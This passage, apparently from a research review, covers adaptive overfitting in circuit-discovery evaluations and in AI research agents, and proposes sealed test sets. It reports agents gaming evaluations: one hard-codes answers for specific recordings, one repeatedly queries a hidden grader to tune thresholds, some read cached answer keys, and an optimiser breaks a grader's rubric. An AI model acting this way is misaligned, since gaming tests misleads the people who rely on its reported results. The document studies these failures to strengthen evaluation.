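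Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) tested this in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*. They wrote 32 variants of four tasks, changing the wording, difficulty or vocabulary but not the task itself. The IOI variants include both orders of the two names, a third person, a distracting extra sentence, the passive voice, and labels such as "Person X" instead of names. For each variant, they found a circuit from 600 prompts, keeping the top 5% of connections. They then measured the circuit's faithfulness on 200 held-out prompts from its own variant and from related ones. Faithfulness is the share of behaviour that remains when they replace the activations outside the circuit.

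A transfer counted as a failure if the circuit from another variant scored lower than the variant's own circuit by more than the noise in the test. The median noise, estimated by resampling the 200 prompts, was 5.6 percentage points. Across three models, 43 of 136 pairs of variants transferred in both directions, 86 in one direction and seven in neither. Of the seven IOI pairs in GPT-2 Small, six transferred in one direction and one in neither.

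GPT-2 Small correctly answers only 61% of the three-person prompts and 68% of the prompts with an extra sentence, so some failures may occur because the network can barely do the task. But four of its seven IOI pairs involve only variants on which it is at least 94% accurate, and none of those pairs transferred both ways either. The counts also don't distinguish shortfalls just above the noise from collapses like one in Qwen2.5-7B. On prompts that list eight objects in boxes and ask what one box contains, that model's circuit for the first box scored 0.93 on questions about that box and 0.27 on questions about the eighth.

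A random split of prompts that put every template on both sides would not reveal any of these failures. The evaluator has to withhold whole templates, and needs a fair number of them. Suppose mean recovery varies between templates with a standard deviation of 0.1, and between pairs from one template with a standard deviation of 0.2. As an estimate for IOI templates in general, the overall mean of n pairs spread evenly over T templates has a standard error of

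√( 0.1²/T + 0.2²/n )

With 15 templates and 1,000 pairs, this is 0.027. Using a million pairs would reduce it only to 0.026, whereas spreading 1,000 pairs over 100 templates would reduce it to 0.012. Applying Hoeffding's inequality to 15 template means gives a half-width of 0.35. These figures all assume that the templates are a random sample from a larger population, but in practice researchers write them by hand.

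Averaging scores over many templates can also hide that a claimed circuit combines two mechanisms. Rai and colleagues showed this by mixing tasks. In GPT-2 Small, a circuit for continuing repeated lists of names scored −0.47 on IOI, which is worse than no circuit, and the IOI circuit scored 0.24 on the lists. A circuit found on an even mixture of both tasks scored 0.63 on each. The pattern held for most of the task pairs they tried, but two pairs in Llama-3.1-8B did not show it under a cruder discovery method. An agent could combine mechanisms from two IOI templates in the same way. Scoring each template separately won't always reveal this, since the mixed circuit did well on both tasks, but it will reveal a circuit that does well on one template and poorly on another.

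### Corrupted prompts and interventions

Rai and colleagues corrupt an IOI prompt by replacing the second mention of the subject with a random third name, as in "When Mary and John went to the store, Peter gave a drink to". The running example uses Mary there instead. The choice of name changes which heads the test can detect. A head that responds to any repeated name behaves the same way on the clean and swapped prompts, since both repeat a name, so patching it changes nothing. A third name removes the repetition, so patching the head may change the output. An agent that sees only swapped names could leave this head out without penalty.

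The strength of the intervention also matters. Asiaee compared a small network for classifying handwritten digits with simplified versions of itself. Each test selected hidden units with probability p, replaced their activations with those from another image, and measured how well the two networks still agreed. When p was 0.2 or less, three measures of agreement were between 0.94 and 0.99, with overlapping confidence intervals. At p = 0.5, agreement on the predicted digit was 0.674, a measure based on the output probabilities was 0.578, and the intervals no longer overlapped.

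The comparison between simplification methods also changed with p. With 128 of 512 units kept, merging units scored 0.956 at p = 0.1, while dropping the least variable ones scored 0.917. At p = 0.5 the scores were 0.483 and 0.493, too close to separate. The network was a digit classifier, so these numbers don't carry over to attention heads, but the same question arises for any circuit test. If an agent develops its claim under mild interventions and the evaluator uses only mild ones too, the test doesn't show how well the claim holds under strong interventions.

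### When the score prefers the worse circuit

Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* whether the more faithful of two equal-sized circuits is also the better one. They scored circuits on 100 validation prompts by how closely their output probabilities matched those of the intact network. They then ran the circuits on 100 other prompts and, for most tasks, counted how often each gave the same answer as the intact network. In this second stage, they always replaced activations outside the circuit with activations from other prompts.

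They compared circuits from four automated discovery methods on four language-model tasks, including IOI. Even when the validation stage used the same kind of replacement, the circuit selected in validation gave worse held-out answers in 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs, depending on the method. Most of these errors were small. On average, the selected circuit was 0.9 to 2.0 percentage points worse, and since one point is one prompt in 100, many of the errors could be sampling noise.

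Other replacements made the score less reliable. Geng and colleagues also built circuits by swapping parts of published ones for outside components. On a task where the network must complete a range of years with a later year, the score misranked 4.4% of pairs when they filled in activations from other prompts and 53.4% when they filled in zeros. With zeros, the preferred circuit was on average 25.5 points worse, far too much to attribute to noise. On IOI, the rate rose from 6.1% to 19.5% with zeros and 24.7% with average activations.

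They attribute the errors to the unusual inputs a circuit receives during the test. To check this, they restored some of the intact network's signals outside the circuits in 100 misranked pairs. In 96 cases they found a set of signals that reversed the ranking on both the validation prompts and the held-out prompts. Restoring most of the signals makes any circuit behave more like the intact network, so the small restorations are better evidence. When they restored about 5% of the signal groups, making up to ten random attempts per pair, they reversed 72 rankings on the validation prompts, and 60 of those reversals held on the held-out prompts. The other 12 failures are ordinary overfitting from selecting on validation data, which showed up only when they tested on the held-out prompts.

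Using a different scoring formula helped little. In the discovered circuits, scores based on output probabilities, logit differences and probability differences all had misranking rates between 16% and 18%. In 1,354 of 15,948 comparisons, all three ranked the worse circuit higher. An evaluator who holds out a second formula will therefore catch some errors, but not those that the formulas share. Comparing the circuit's answers with the network's is a more independent check, although it still requires an intervention, which disturbs the mechanism.

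Scores can also mislead on unusual prompts. Wu and colleagues found a prompt on which a circuit with 31 connections had an error of 0.27 and a larger circuit had an error of about 80, where 0 is perfect. They traced such extremes to prompts on which the full network barely shows the behaviour. The formula divides by the size of the behaviour, so a modest difference becomes a huge error when the behaviour is tiny. They consider this variation largely harmless because it reveals little about the circuit's quality.

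Recovery has the same kind of denominator. Suppose the patched run's logit difference is 0.7 below the clean run's on each of two prompt pairs. If corruption lowers the logit difference by 7.0 on the first pair and 0.7 on the second, their recovery scores are 0.90 and 0. The mean is 0.45, but adding up the logit differences before dividing gives 6.3/7.7, or 0.82. Clipping limits the problem but doesn't remove it. An agent that sees a score for each pair could raise its average by concentrating on pairs with little behaviour to explain, so the evaluator should fix the averaging rule, and any rule for excluding pairs, before testing begins.

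### Other tasks and other networks

A circuit can pass every test on indirect object identification (IOI) because the network depends on it for almost every task. Li and Subramani measured this in five models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families. For each of six tasks, they recorded how much accuracy fell when they set the task's own circuit to zero, and how much it fell when they did this to the other tasks' circuits. With one standard method for finding circuits made of attention heads and MLPs, removing a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's circuit. These circuits were also very stable within a task. Typically, 89% of the components in a single example's circuit appeared in the circuits for at least half of the task's examples.

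The pattern reversed for circuits made of individual neurons inside the MLPs. Ablating these circuits hurt their own task by 29.4 points more than ablating other circuits did, but typically only 4% of an example's circuit recurred across the task. The result for whole components may not apply to a claim about a few name mover heads, because MLPs made up much of Li and Subramani's circuits, and nearly all of the circuits in the Gemma models. That result does show that a circuit's stability across held-out IOI prompts is not evidence that it is specific to IOI. Testing for specificity requires at least one control task.

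Another network is necessary only if the claim extends beyond GPT-2 Small. A test on one network is a sample of one for claims about language models in general, however many prompts the evaluator draws. A less familiar network is also useful because new prompts don't hide an answer that the agent learned in training. Haklay and colleagues found that GPT-5, like Claude Opus 4.1, could describe the published IOI circuit when asked, including the roles of the name movers and some specific heads.

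### Estimation and identification

With enough data, the evaluator can learn the population mean of a score almost exactly. Statisticians call this problem estimation. They use the term identification for the separate problem of whether that mean, even if known exactly, would single out the mechanism. A holdout addresses only estimation, and Asiaee says the same of the confidence intervals in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*.

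Asiaee's three-head and 13-head IOI circuits, which had almost the same recovery, illustrate the difference. If one agent presented the three-head circuit as the complete mechanism and another presented the 13-head circuit, their claims would contradict each other, but both would pass at 0.90 on a holdout of any size.

*Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "equivalence class" for a set of explanations that the available experiments can't tell apart. It compares them to two iron filings, one of them magnetised, that look and weigh the same. Telling the filings apart takes a different test, such as bringing a magnet near them. According to the paper, removing a circuit shows how behaviour changes on the tested prompts, but not that the behaviour has a unique location in the network.

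For circuits, an evaluator could separate the two claims with a different intervention, replacing the activations of all the heads outside the three-head circuit. Name movers rely on earlier heads, so the circuit should do much worse under this test. The test would not rule out other explanations.

Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, list three assumptions behind activation patching:

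- the claimed components account for all the causal paths;
- patching doesn't switch on a parallel path that is normally dormant;
- the metric reflects the property that the claim is about.

They argue that researchers should state such assumptions, test at least one, and say how the conclusion would change if it failed. They found no section devoted to identification assumptions in ten hand-picked papers, and judged that five of the papers treated a validation score as sufficient support for a causal claim. A second audit of 30 papers also found none, but its two coders saw only titles, abstracts and publication details, so that result is weak evidence of what the papers contain.

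No finite set of experiments rules out every alternative, so an evaluator who finds this standard too demanding can ask for a narrower claim, such as "Patching these heads restores at least 90% of the logit difference on prompts from these templates." This claim describes the effect of an intervention, and a holdout can test it without establishing whether the heads are the whole mechanism. The assumptions become necessary when the agent also claims that GPT-2 Small uses these heads to identify indirect objects.

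### A holdout for the IOI claim

In the running example, the evaluator could give the agent 10 of the 15 templates and withhold the other five. New pairs are easy to generate, so each withheld template can have 1,000 of its own. With 95% confidence, all five measured means then lie within 0.051 of their population values. The evaluator should set a pass mark for every test in advance. If a claim must pass every test, the evaluator will reject more false claims but also more good ones.

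The withheld templates need more protection than the pairs, because a new random seed can generate more pairs but not five more templates. If the agent learns how it scored on the templates and revises its claim, they become discovery data. The withheld corruption rule, interventions and metric need the same protection for the same reasons.

| Part of the test | Agent may use | Holdout uses | Protects against |
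|---|---|---|---|
| Names, places, objects | Any number of generated pairs | New pairs for every query | Fitting particular prompts |
| Templates | Ten templates | Five others, scored separately | Fitting the wording |
| Corrupted prompt | Swapped name | Swapped name and third name | A circuit that works for only one contrast |
| Intervention | Patching the claimed heads | Also replacing the heads outside the circuit | Leaving out heads that the mechanism needs |
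| Metric | Recovery of the logit difference | Also agreement with the intact network's answers | Fitting quirks of the formula |
| Control task | IOI only | Also continuing repeated lists | Mistaking general-purpose heads for IOI heads |
| Network | GPT-2 Small | Another network, if the claim is general | Generalising from one network, or recalling a published circuit |

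## How much research agents overfit in practice

Nobody appears to have published how much interpretability agents overfit held-out circuit tests. Most of the evidence comes from agents that do machine learning research. Such an agent edits training code, trains a model and uses the validation score to decide what to try next, much as an interpretability agent uses test results to revise a claim about a circuit.

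The closest measurement in interpretability comes from *Agentic-imodels* (2026), which studied predictive models rather than circuits. Coding agents wrote models meant to be both accurate and easy to interpret, and improved them against a development set of interpretability tests. Some of the models did much worse on 157 held-out tests than on the development tests, most clearly those written by one configuration of OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. *Agentic-imodels* describes the drop as a sign of possible reward hacking, which means raising a score without improving what the score is supposed to measure. Harder held-out tests could explain part of the drop, but they should have lowered every model's score.

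### Agents that see only a score

Bertran and colleagues ran Claude Opus agents on eight machine learning tasks. For each task, they made a training set, a validation set that gave the agents feedback, and a holdout set that the agents never queried. The holdout set was the same size as the validation set.

| Task | Training data | Validation set and holdout, each |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting income from census records | 150,000 | 50,000 |
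| Classifying synthetic gene-expression data | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| Judging the sentiment of sentences | 67,000 | 20,000 |
| Classifying small images (CIFAR-10) | 50,000 | 5,000 |
| Training an image generator (CIFAR-100) | 50,000 | 5,000 |
| Classifying images into 1,000 classes (ImageNet) | 1.28 million | 25,000 |
| Predicting which chatbot answer people prefer | 160,000 | 5,000 |
| Language modelling (WikiText-103) | 100 million tokens | 5 million tokens |

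The agents could not read the validation examples. They submitted a model to a scoring program and got back one number. Their instructions were neutral and told them to try a range of approaches and choose among them by the metric. Some agents ran for several hundred iterations. On all eight tasks, the validation and holdout scores improved together, and no gap developed between them.

In a second set of runs, the agents learned only whether each model had beaten the previous best. On the five classification tasks, the validation and holdout accuracies differed by 0.0 to 1.9 percentage points. With 5,000 examples in each set, chance alone typically produces a difference of 0.5 to 1 point, so it is enough to explain most of these gaps.

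Bertran and colleagues then tried to make the agents overfit. They told the agents to maximise validation performance at all costs and let them read the validation examples. For several tasks they also shrank the validation set or added wrong labels, changes that reward memorisation. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation score was more than 10% better than the holdout score. An agent with a validation accuracy of 0.88, for example, would have had a holdout accuracy below 0.80. The two scores usually moved together early in a run and separated when the agent began training or fine-tuning on validation examples.

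The contrast is large, but the two conditions differed in instructions, access and sometimes data, so we can't tell which of these mattered most. The second condition also measures something cruder than adaptive overfitting, because its agents had the answers and trained on them. An agent that sees only scores has to infer the validation set's quirks from its transcript. The first condition is a better guide for such agents, and overfitting in that condition was too small to see.

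### Choosing a winner by a noisy score

An earlier result looks much worse. *AI Research Agents for Machine Learning* (Toledo, Hambardzumyan and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on 22 past Kaggle competitions from the MLE-bench benchmark and measured how often an agent's final entry would have won a medal. The agents chose that entry by cross-validation, which repeatedly trains a model on part of the training data and scores it on the rest.

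For one agent, the medal rate implied by its validation scores kept rising over 24 hours, while its actual medal rate levelled off and then fell slightly. When the researchers picked the final entry by test score instead of validation score, the medal rate rose by 9 to 13 percentage points, depending on the search method. They called this systematic overfitting.

Most of the loss came from choosing the final entry. Two of the search methods did no better when they used test scores throughout the search than when they used them only to pick the final entry. The greedy methods, which always build on the current best solution, gained 15 to 17 points from using test scores throughout, and more than 60% of that gain came from the final choice.

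These figures overstate the overfitting, because an entry chosen for its test score got that score partly by luck. Among the 100 equally good circuits described earlier, the top scorer on the 1,000 test pairs would beat a circuit chosen on other data by about 0.016 on those pairs. That gap is entirely luck, but it could be mistaken for the harm done by choosing on the wrong data.

Some of the same researchers later asked whether the decline was overfitting at all. In *AIRA2*, Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues (2026) built an agent with a stricter scoring procedure. They fixed the split of the labelled data before each search, with 80% for training, 10% for scoring candidates during the search and 10% for choosing the final entry. A separate program did the scoring, and the agent saw scores but no labels. In the comparison runs, agents chose their own validation splits and reported their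 own scores, as in the earlier work.

The experiment measured the agent's performance on 30 competitions by percentile rank, which is roughly the percentage of human entrants the agent would have beaten. With self-reported scores, the agent's average fell from 56.8 after 24 hours to 56.3 after 72. With the hidden, fixed evaluation, it rose from 71.8 to 76.0 over the same period.

Choosing the final entry on the untouched 10% made little difference, though it should have helped noticeably if the agent had been overfitting the data that scored its candidates. Test performance also kept rising when the researchers chose entries by the search score. They concluded that unreliable scoring had caused the earlier decline. Some candidates had won because their validation split happened to suit them, and bugs in the agents' evaluation code had sometimes produced perfect scores regardless of the data.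 The researchers added that true overfitting might still appear once agents have more computing power.

This is good evidence that the agents ended up with good solutions, but weaker evidence that the search scores were accurate, because scores can be inflated even while the solutions improve. That inflation may not matter to an engineer who wants the best available model, but it matters to an evaluator who accepts a circuit at a mean recovery of 0.90, because the number is part of the claim.

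The result also suggests that the evaluator should draw new prompt pairs in each round, rather than for every query, and score both the new circuit and the current best on them. If each circuit gets its own pairs, a circuit can win because its pairs were easy. Suppose recovery has a standard deviation of 0.2 across pairs, and the change in recovery from swapping one head has a standard deviation of 0.02. With 1,000 pairs per circuit, the standard error of the difference in mean recovery is about 0.009 if the circuits have separate pairs and 0.0006 if they share them.

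### What agents do with more detailed feedback

*Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (Askarbekuly, Al Mdfaa et al., 2026) compared two coding agents on the task of using an error-prone automatic transcript to identify which verses of the Quran a person had recited. Claude Code (running Claude Opus 4.8) and Codex (running GPT-5.5) each made three attempts, each limited to 30 experiments or one hour. The score added up three kinds of error, so lower was better, and an empty program scored 2.0.

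In the first study, the agents were scored on the same 258 recordings they worked with. After each experiment, a failure report listed the right answer for every recording they had got wrong. All six attempts produced much the same algorithm. Claude Code stopped after 12 or 13 experiments, but Codex kept going and began hard-coding answers for particular recordings, including a rule that matched one garbled transcript directly to its verse.

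In the second study, the researchers held out 107 recordings, told both agents about the holdout, removed the answers from the failure reports, and isolated the runs from one another.

| Range over three attempts | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Study 1: final score | 0.062–0.088 | 0.005–0.010 |
| Study 1: verse numbers written into the code | 0 | 19–41 |
| Study 2: score on the recordings the agent used | 0.044–0.098 | 0.008–0.045 |
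| Study 2: score on held-out recordings | 0.080–0.153 | 0.079–0.588 |
| Study 2: held-out score without rejection errors | 0.080–0.153 | 0.079–0.088 |

The memorised answers disappeared, but four changes were made together, so nobody can tell which one removed them. Scores were still inflated. Two of Codex's attempts had errors of about 0.008 on the recordings they had used, and 0.079 and 0.087 on the held-out ones, roughly ten times as large.

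Askarbekuly and colleagues predicted that Codex would show a much larger gap than Claude Code, and on average it did (0.231 versus 0.052). But nearly all of that difference comes from a single recording. The held-out set had only two recordings that weren't recitations, and one Codex attempt failed to reject one of them, which added 0.5 to that attempt's gap. Without that error, Codex's average gap is 0.065. Codex's scores overstated the quality of its programs more than Claude Code's did, but the programs were still good, and slightly better than Claude Code's at the main task on held-out recordings.

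Another agent overfitted, or at least tried to, by tuning against the hidden grader. In *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch*, Fei, Liu and colleagues (2026) examined 800 runs of research agents on 100 tasks. In one run, an agent using the model GLM-5.2 trained reasonable classifiers for detecting attacks on computer networks. It then wrote a script that tried different decision thresholds, sent each set of predictions to the grader, and kept the threshold that scored best. The log recorded 128 calls. The automated judge that reviewed the runs still marked this one valid, but Fei and colleagues thought its margin over the best published result came mostly from the tuning.

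The case shows that an agent will do this when nothing limits its queries, but not how much it gained by luck. A threshold is a single number, so it can't hold much information about the test set. If a hidden test set contained 10,000 records, trying 128 thresholds fixed in advance would increase the Hoeffding half-width only from 0.014 to 0.021. Some of the improvement may have been real, for example if the agent had learned what proportion of the hidden records were attacks. That advantage would carry over to new records from the same source, but the comparison with published methods would still be unfair.

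Two case studies of more open-ended research found no significant reward hacking in the agents' logs and code. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents the research questions from two unpublished papers, with six days and $3,000 of model use for each question. The agents tended to start with ambitious claims and drop them when experiments failed.

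Kirgis and colleagues made only five runs, including two pilots, and defined reward hacking narrowly, as hiding or misrepresenting evidence to support a more compelling conclusion. An agent can overfit a holdout without doing either. A researcher who had co-written one of the original papers reviewed an agent's work and thought its results clearly came from "post hoc choices". The agents also had no held-out score to improve. They got written reviews from other AI systems, and usually responded to serious criticism by narrowing their claims and adding caveats. That can be an honest response, but an interpretability agent that responded to holdout failures the same way would end up with a claim full of exceptions, which is the kind that fits a holdout most easily.

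### Smaller holdouts

Two older studies examined test sets that human researchers had reused for years. As Bertran and colleagues recount, Recht and colleagues (2019) built new test sets for the image benchmarks CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Accuracy dropped noticeably on the new images, but improvements on the old test sets mostly carried over, which suggests that adaptive overfitting was not the main cause of the drop. Roelofs and colleagues (2019) compared public and final rankings in more than 100 Kaggle competitions and found little evidence of substantial overfitting.

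The number of test examples is one reason for caution in applying this record to circuits. The table assumes scores with a standard deviation of 0.2. The third column gives the average amount by which luck inflates the top score among 100 unrelated, equally good candidates. The last column gives the Hoeffding half-width after 100 rounds of pass/fail feedback in which the agent may continue after passing.

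| Test examples | Where this size occurs | Inflation of the best of 100 | Half-width after 100 pass/fail answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | Largest validation set in Bertran and colleagues | 0.002 | 0.03 |
| 5,000 | Smallest in the same study | 0.007 | 0.09 |
| 1,000 | The running IOI example | 0.016 | 0.19 |
| 200 | Li and Subramani's circuit tests | 0.035 | 0.43 |
| 64 | The GPT-2 Small experiment in *Sparse Internal Control of Language Models* | 0.063 | 0.76 |

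An agent that behaved just like those of Bertran and colleagues could therefore overfit a typical circuit holdout several times as much as those agents overfit theirs, and the mild results from machine learning would give no reason to expect this.

### Do the explanations carry over to circuits?

Researchers have offered several explanations for why test sets stay reliable after so much reuse. Each depends on how people or agents work in practice, so whether it also applies to a circuit holdout depends on the claims the agent submits.

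#### Similar models

Mania and colleagues (2019) argued that the models people submit to a benchmark mostly make the same predictions. A thousand nearly identical models are much less likely to include one with a lucky score than a thousand unrelated models.

Circuits that differ by one head should benefit in the same way. Suppose an agent submits 100 variants of a circuit, each of which changes recovery on a prompt pair by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.02. On 1,000 pairs, luck inflates the best variant's average recovery by about 0.0016, a tenth of the inflation for unrelated circuits. But this similarity only limits the inflation in each round of selection, and an agent can go through many rounds. In the earlier example of tidying up a circuit, 144 tiny changes were enough to produce a false pass.

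The evaluator can check how similar the claims are by comparing their recovery scores pair by pair, which is more reliable than counting shared heads.

#### Short descriptions

Bertran and colleagues favour the explanation that successful strategies are short. One of their agents designed a language model with about 30 non-default settings, and a fresh agent matched its holdout performance from a 16-token description, which is too short to hold much information about the quirks of a validation set.

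A plain circuit claim is short too. Naming three of GPT-2 Small's 144 heads takes about 19 bits, or 19 yes/no choices, and naming 26 takes about 95. Exceptions quickly make a claim longer. The claim that assigned one of two circuits to each of 200 groups of prompts needs 200 bits for the assignments alone, and the assignments were the part that fitted noise.

The 16-token description also relied on common knowledge, because it could name a known training technique and leave the other agent to fill in the details. Interpretability has little such shorthand. The seventh head in the fifth layer of an unstudied network, for example, has no familiar role. "The published IOI circuit" is an exception. A claim that an agent recalls from its training can't have been overfitted to newly drawn pairs, but it also doesn't show that the agent can find circuits.

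#### Restricted analysts

A third explanation builds on Blum and Hardt's point that people don't usually attack a test set. Zrnic and Hardt (2019) modelled analysts who give most weight to recent results or stay close to their first ideas, and showed that these habits limit overfitting. Some agents fit this description rather well. One agent that Kirgis and colleagues studied planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five hours.

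Other agents show less restraint. GLM-5.2 wrote a loop to query the grader, and Codex ran up to 17 more experiments after Claude Code would have stopped. Parkhamchuk and Payne's agent rephrased one explanation 45 times. Restraint seems to vary with the model and perhaps with the instructions, so an evaluator shouldn't count on it. An evaluator can instead limit the number of queries, which restrains any agent.

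### Measuring overfitting without knowing the mechanism

Overfitting is also harder to detect in interpretability because the right answer is usually unknown. Khan and colleagues got around this by compiling small networks whose mechanisms they knew, but they caution that these circuits are smaller, more structured and more algorithmic than many in naturally trained language models. For naturally trained networks, researchers usually compare the agent's explanation with an expert's. Haklay and colleagues warn that expert explanations can be subjective or incomplete, so an agent that disagrees with the expert may be right.

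Agents also tend to set themselves easy tests when they have no answer key. Seventy of Fei and colleagues' 100 tasks had no target to score against, and their automated judge found circular validation or reliance on shortcuts in 69% of the 800 runs. A circuit agent could do the same by testing its claim only with interventions that could not have disproved it.

Researchers can still measure holdout overfitting on IOI, because that requires only new prompt pairs, not the right answer. An experiment could let agents revise their claims over 100 queries to a holdout of 1,000 pairs, then score the final claims on 100,000 new pairs. If scores on individual pairs have a standard deviation of 0.2, the new average would have a standard error of about 0.0006, small enough to reveal even slight inflation in the holdout score.

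Repeating the experiment with a holdout of 64 or 200 pairs would show how much its size matters. The researchers could also vary the feedback, from pass/fail to a score for every pair, and allow exceptions in some runs but not others. Each agent's first claim, written before it saw any holdout results, would serve as a control, because the claim's scores on the holdout and on the new pairs should differ only by chance.

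## Sealed test sets

Adaptive overfitting requires feedback from the test set, so an evaluator can prevent it by withholding that feedback. A sealed test set is a holdout that the agent cannot read. The evaluator uses it only to test a frozen claim, which is fixed in writing and code beforehand, and nobody revises the claim in response to the result. AIRA2's hidden evaluation was not sealed by this definition, because the agent received scores from it throughout the search.

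In *Closed-loop Auto Research for Molecular Property Prediction*, Ning, Li and colleagues (2026) call this approach certify-after-search. They contrast it with constrain-during-search, in which the agent queries the holdout as it works but a mechanism limits what it can learn. With a sealed set, the agent can search its discovery data in any way. In the running example, the ordinary half-width of 0.043 applies to the final claim however many circuits the agent considered.

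### Running the test

For the IOI claim, the evaluator would:

1. store 1,000 prompt pairs where neither the agent nor any program it runs can reach them;
2. write the scoring code, including the pass mark, and debug it on discovery data;
3. receive the claim as a file that lists each head by layer and index, and publish a hash of the claim and the code (a short fingerprint that changes if anyone edits either);
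4. run the code once on the 1,000 pairs;
5. publish the score, without giving the agent another attempt on the same pairs.

Telling the agent not to look at the stored pairs is not enough. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes commercial systems in which language models rewrote prompts to score better on tests. Some agents scored 100% by reading answer keys cached in their working environment, but their real pass rate was 68%.

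The scoring code needs as much care as the data. In one of Wahi's early prototypes, a language model graded the quality of code from 1 to 5, and an optimiser rewrote the grader's instructions to bring its ratings closer to human ones. The optimiser replaced the rubric with a placeholder. The grader then returned prose without ratings, and the evaluation software silently filled in a 3 for every rating. Because 3 happened to be closer to the human average, the measured error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, and the system promoted the broken version. A circuit scorer that skips any pair on which the patched run fails would have a similar flaw. The evaluator should decide in advance to count such pairs as a recovery of 0.

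The claim file must be equally exact. If it listed only "the name mover heads", the evaluator would have to choose which heads to patch, and might do so after seeing some results.

### After a failure

Suppose the claim scores 0.88 and fails. The agent may revise it, but the evaluator should test the revision on 1,000 new pairs, because the agent learns something about the old pairs even if it is told only that the claim failed.

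Reusing the old pairs once would do limited harm. The half-width grows from 0.043 to 0.047 if the agent learned only that it had failed, and to 0.064 if it learned the score to two decimals. But feedback from these pairs has now helped to shape the claim, as discovery data do, and every further answer widens the interval. The evaluator also has to count all the feedback, some of which is easy to miss. For example, an engineer might restart the agent with a hint about what went wrong, or another agent might read the score on a public leaderboard. With new pairs, the evaluator doesn't need to trace this earlier feedback.

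New pairs don't remove the problem of repeated tries, so the evaluator still has to report how many sealed tests the agent has used. Once the evaluator retires the old pairs, the agent can use them as discovery data and study where its circuit failed.

In *SoL-Pi*, Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026) applied a strict version of these rules when they used AI agents to improve a coding agent's harness, the software that manages its tools and working context. They fixed the metrics and the acceptance rule before the search, froze each candidate before its held-out test, and rejected candidates that failed instead of repairing them.

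People can break the seal on a test set even when the agents never see a result. With the model used in the search, the complete SoL-Pi harness averaged 42.0 points on the held-out benchmark, compared with 44.8 for the original harness, and cost a third less to run. Liu and colleagues also report a "Performance" version that averaged 47.2. They chose it from four versions, each with a single change to the original harness, because it scored highest on that same benchmark. With a second model, another of the four scored highest. The 47.2 therefore includes some luck from picking the best of four, and measuring how much would require new tasks.

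### MIB and the BlackboxNLP shared task

MIB, the interpretability benchmark from Mueller and colleagues, has private test sets that come close to being sealed. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes their use in an open competition. For each combination of task and network, such as IOI in GPT-2 Small, a team uploaded either nine circuits, ranging from at most 0.1% of the network to at most 50%, or an importance score for every component or connection, from which the organisers built the nine circuits. The organisers ran each circuit on the private prompts, replacing the activations outside it with those from a counterfactual prompt, and posted the scores on a leaderboard. Three teams entered eight methods for finding circuits.

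The private IOI prompts use names and direct objects that appear in neither the training data nor the public test set, so a circuit can't do well just because it suits particular names. But teams could see how MIB paired each public prompt with its counterfactual. Arad and colleagues describe nothing else new in the private set, so it may not test other choices that affect a score, such as the corruption rule.

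A circuit file is safe to accept because it is only a list and can't read the test data. The competition's other track, on locating concepts in a network's activations, also accepted Python scripts. An organiser who runs a stranger's code alongside private data has to make sure the code can't copy the data out.

The private sets vary greatly in size. The table gives 95% half-widths for a score between 0 and 1, such as recovery. The last column assumes a team has made 22 submissions and seen one score, to two decimals, after each.

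| Task | Private items | Half-width, one frozen claim | Half-width, 22nd submission |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 1,000 | 0.043 | 0.22 |
| Addition | 1,000 | 0.043 | 0.22 |
| Subtraction | 1,000 | 0.043 | 0.22 |
| Multiple-choice questions about colours | 50 | 0.19 | no guarantee |
| ARC science questions, easy | 1,188 | 0.039 | 0.21 |
| ARC science questions, challenge | 586 | 0.056 | 0.29 |

With 50 multiple-choice items, a measured recovery of 0.90 is compatible with a population mean of about 0.71, even for a single frozen claim. The half-widths don't apply directly to MIB's own metrics, which can exceed 1. On IOI in GPT-2 Small, for example, the submitted methods scored between 1.89 and 2.43 on the area under the curve of faithfulness against circuit size.

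The multiple-choice set is small, which makes its ranking of methods hard to interpret. On the network Qwen-2.5, four submitted methods had errors between 0.04 and 0.08, where 0 is perfect, and the results tables give no confidence intervals. Because all the methods were tested on the same 50 items, comparing them item by item could be more precise than the half-width of 0.19 suggests, but this would require each method's score on each item.

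The figure of 22 submissions assumes two a week for about 11 weeks, from the call on 14 May to the deadline on 1 August. According to BlackboxNLP's *Shared Task* (2025), a team could submit up to twice a week, not counting files that failed a format check, and the rules state no overall limit. Teams could therefore be scored on the hidden private set repeatedly. The last column of the table is a worst case, since teams also had a public test set for quick experiments and there is no sign that any team tuned its methods against the private scores. Still, the rules allowed enough feedback to invalidate the simple interval, and the leaderboard stayed open after the competition ended.

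The organisers could have closed the gap by testing entries once more after the deadline. A contest described in AIcrowd's *Phase 1 final evaluation question* does this. Its organisers score every entry on 50 public and 50 private neural networks. At the end of the phase, each team selects up to two entries, and the organisers rerun them on a new set of randomly generated networks.

### Drawing the test after the freeze

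The result of a circuit test comes from running the network, which the agent usually has, so the organiser can't hide the answers as in most machine learning competitions, where entrants have no way to compute them. The agent can write its own IOI prompts, patch the heads it chooses and compute recovery without querying the evaluator. MIB's arithmetic tasks use two numbers of up to two digits, which makes at most 10,000 pairs per operation, so an agent could run the network on all of them. It could also guess that the evaluator will corrupt prompts with a third name or replace the heads outside the circuit, and try both.

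This kind of rehearsal isn't adaptive overfitting, because a circuit tuned on 100,000 random IOI pairs probably does have a high mean recovery over IOI pairs in general, and a test on 1,000 others will correctly show that. It does, however, stop the evaluator from surprising the agent. If the agent has practised a third-name test, passing it shows that the circuit works with a third name, but is little evidence of how the circuit handles corruptions the agent hasn't prepared for.

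A secret test set can leak before the agent freezes its claim. Anyone who copies the set can fit a claim to its pairs, and the evaluator may not know that the scores have become meaningless. The evaluator can prevent this by creating the test only after the claim is frozen. The templates, the names and the intervention distribution can be public, because Hoeffding's inequality requires only that the claim not depend on which pairs the evaluator draws.

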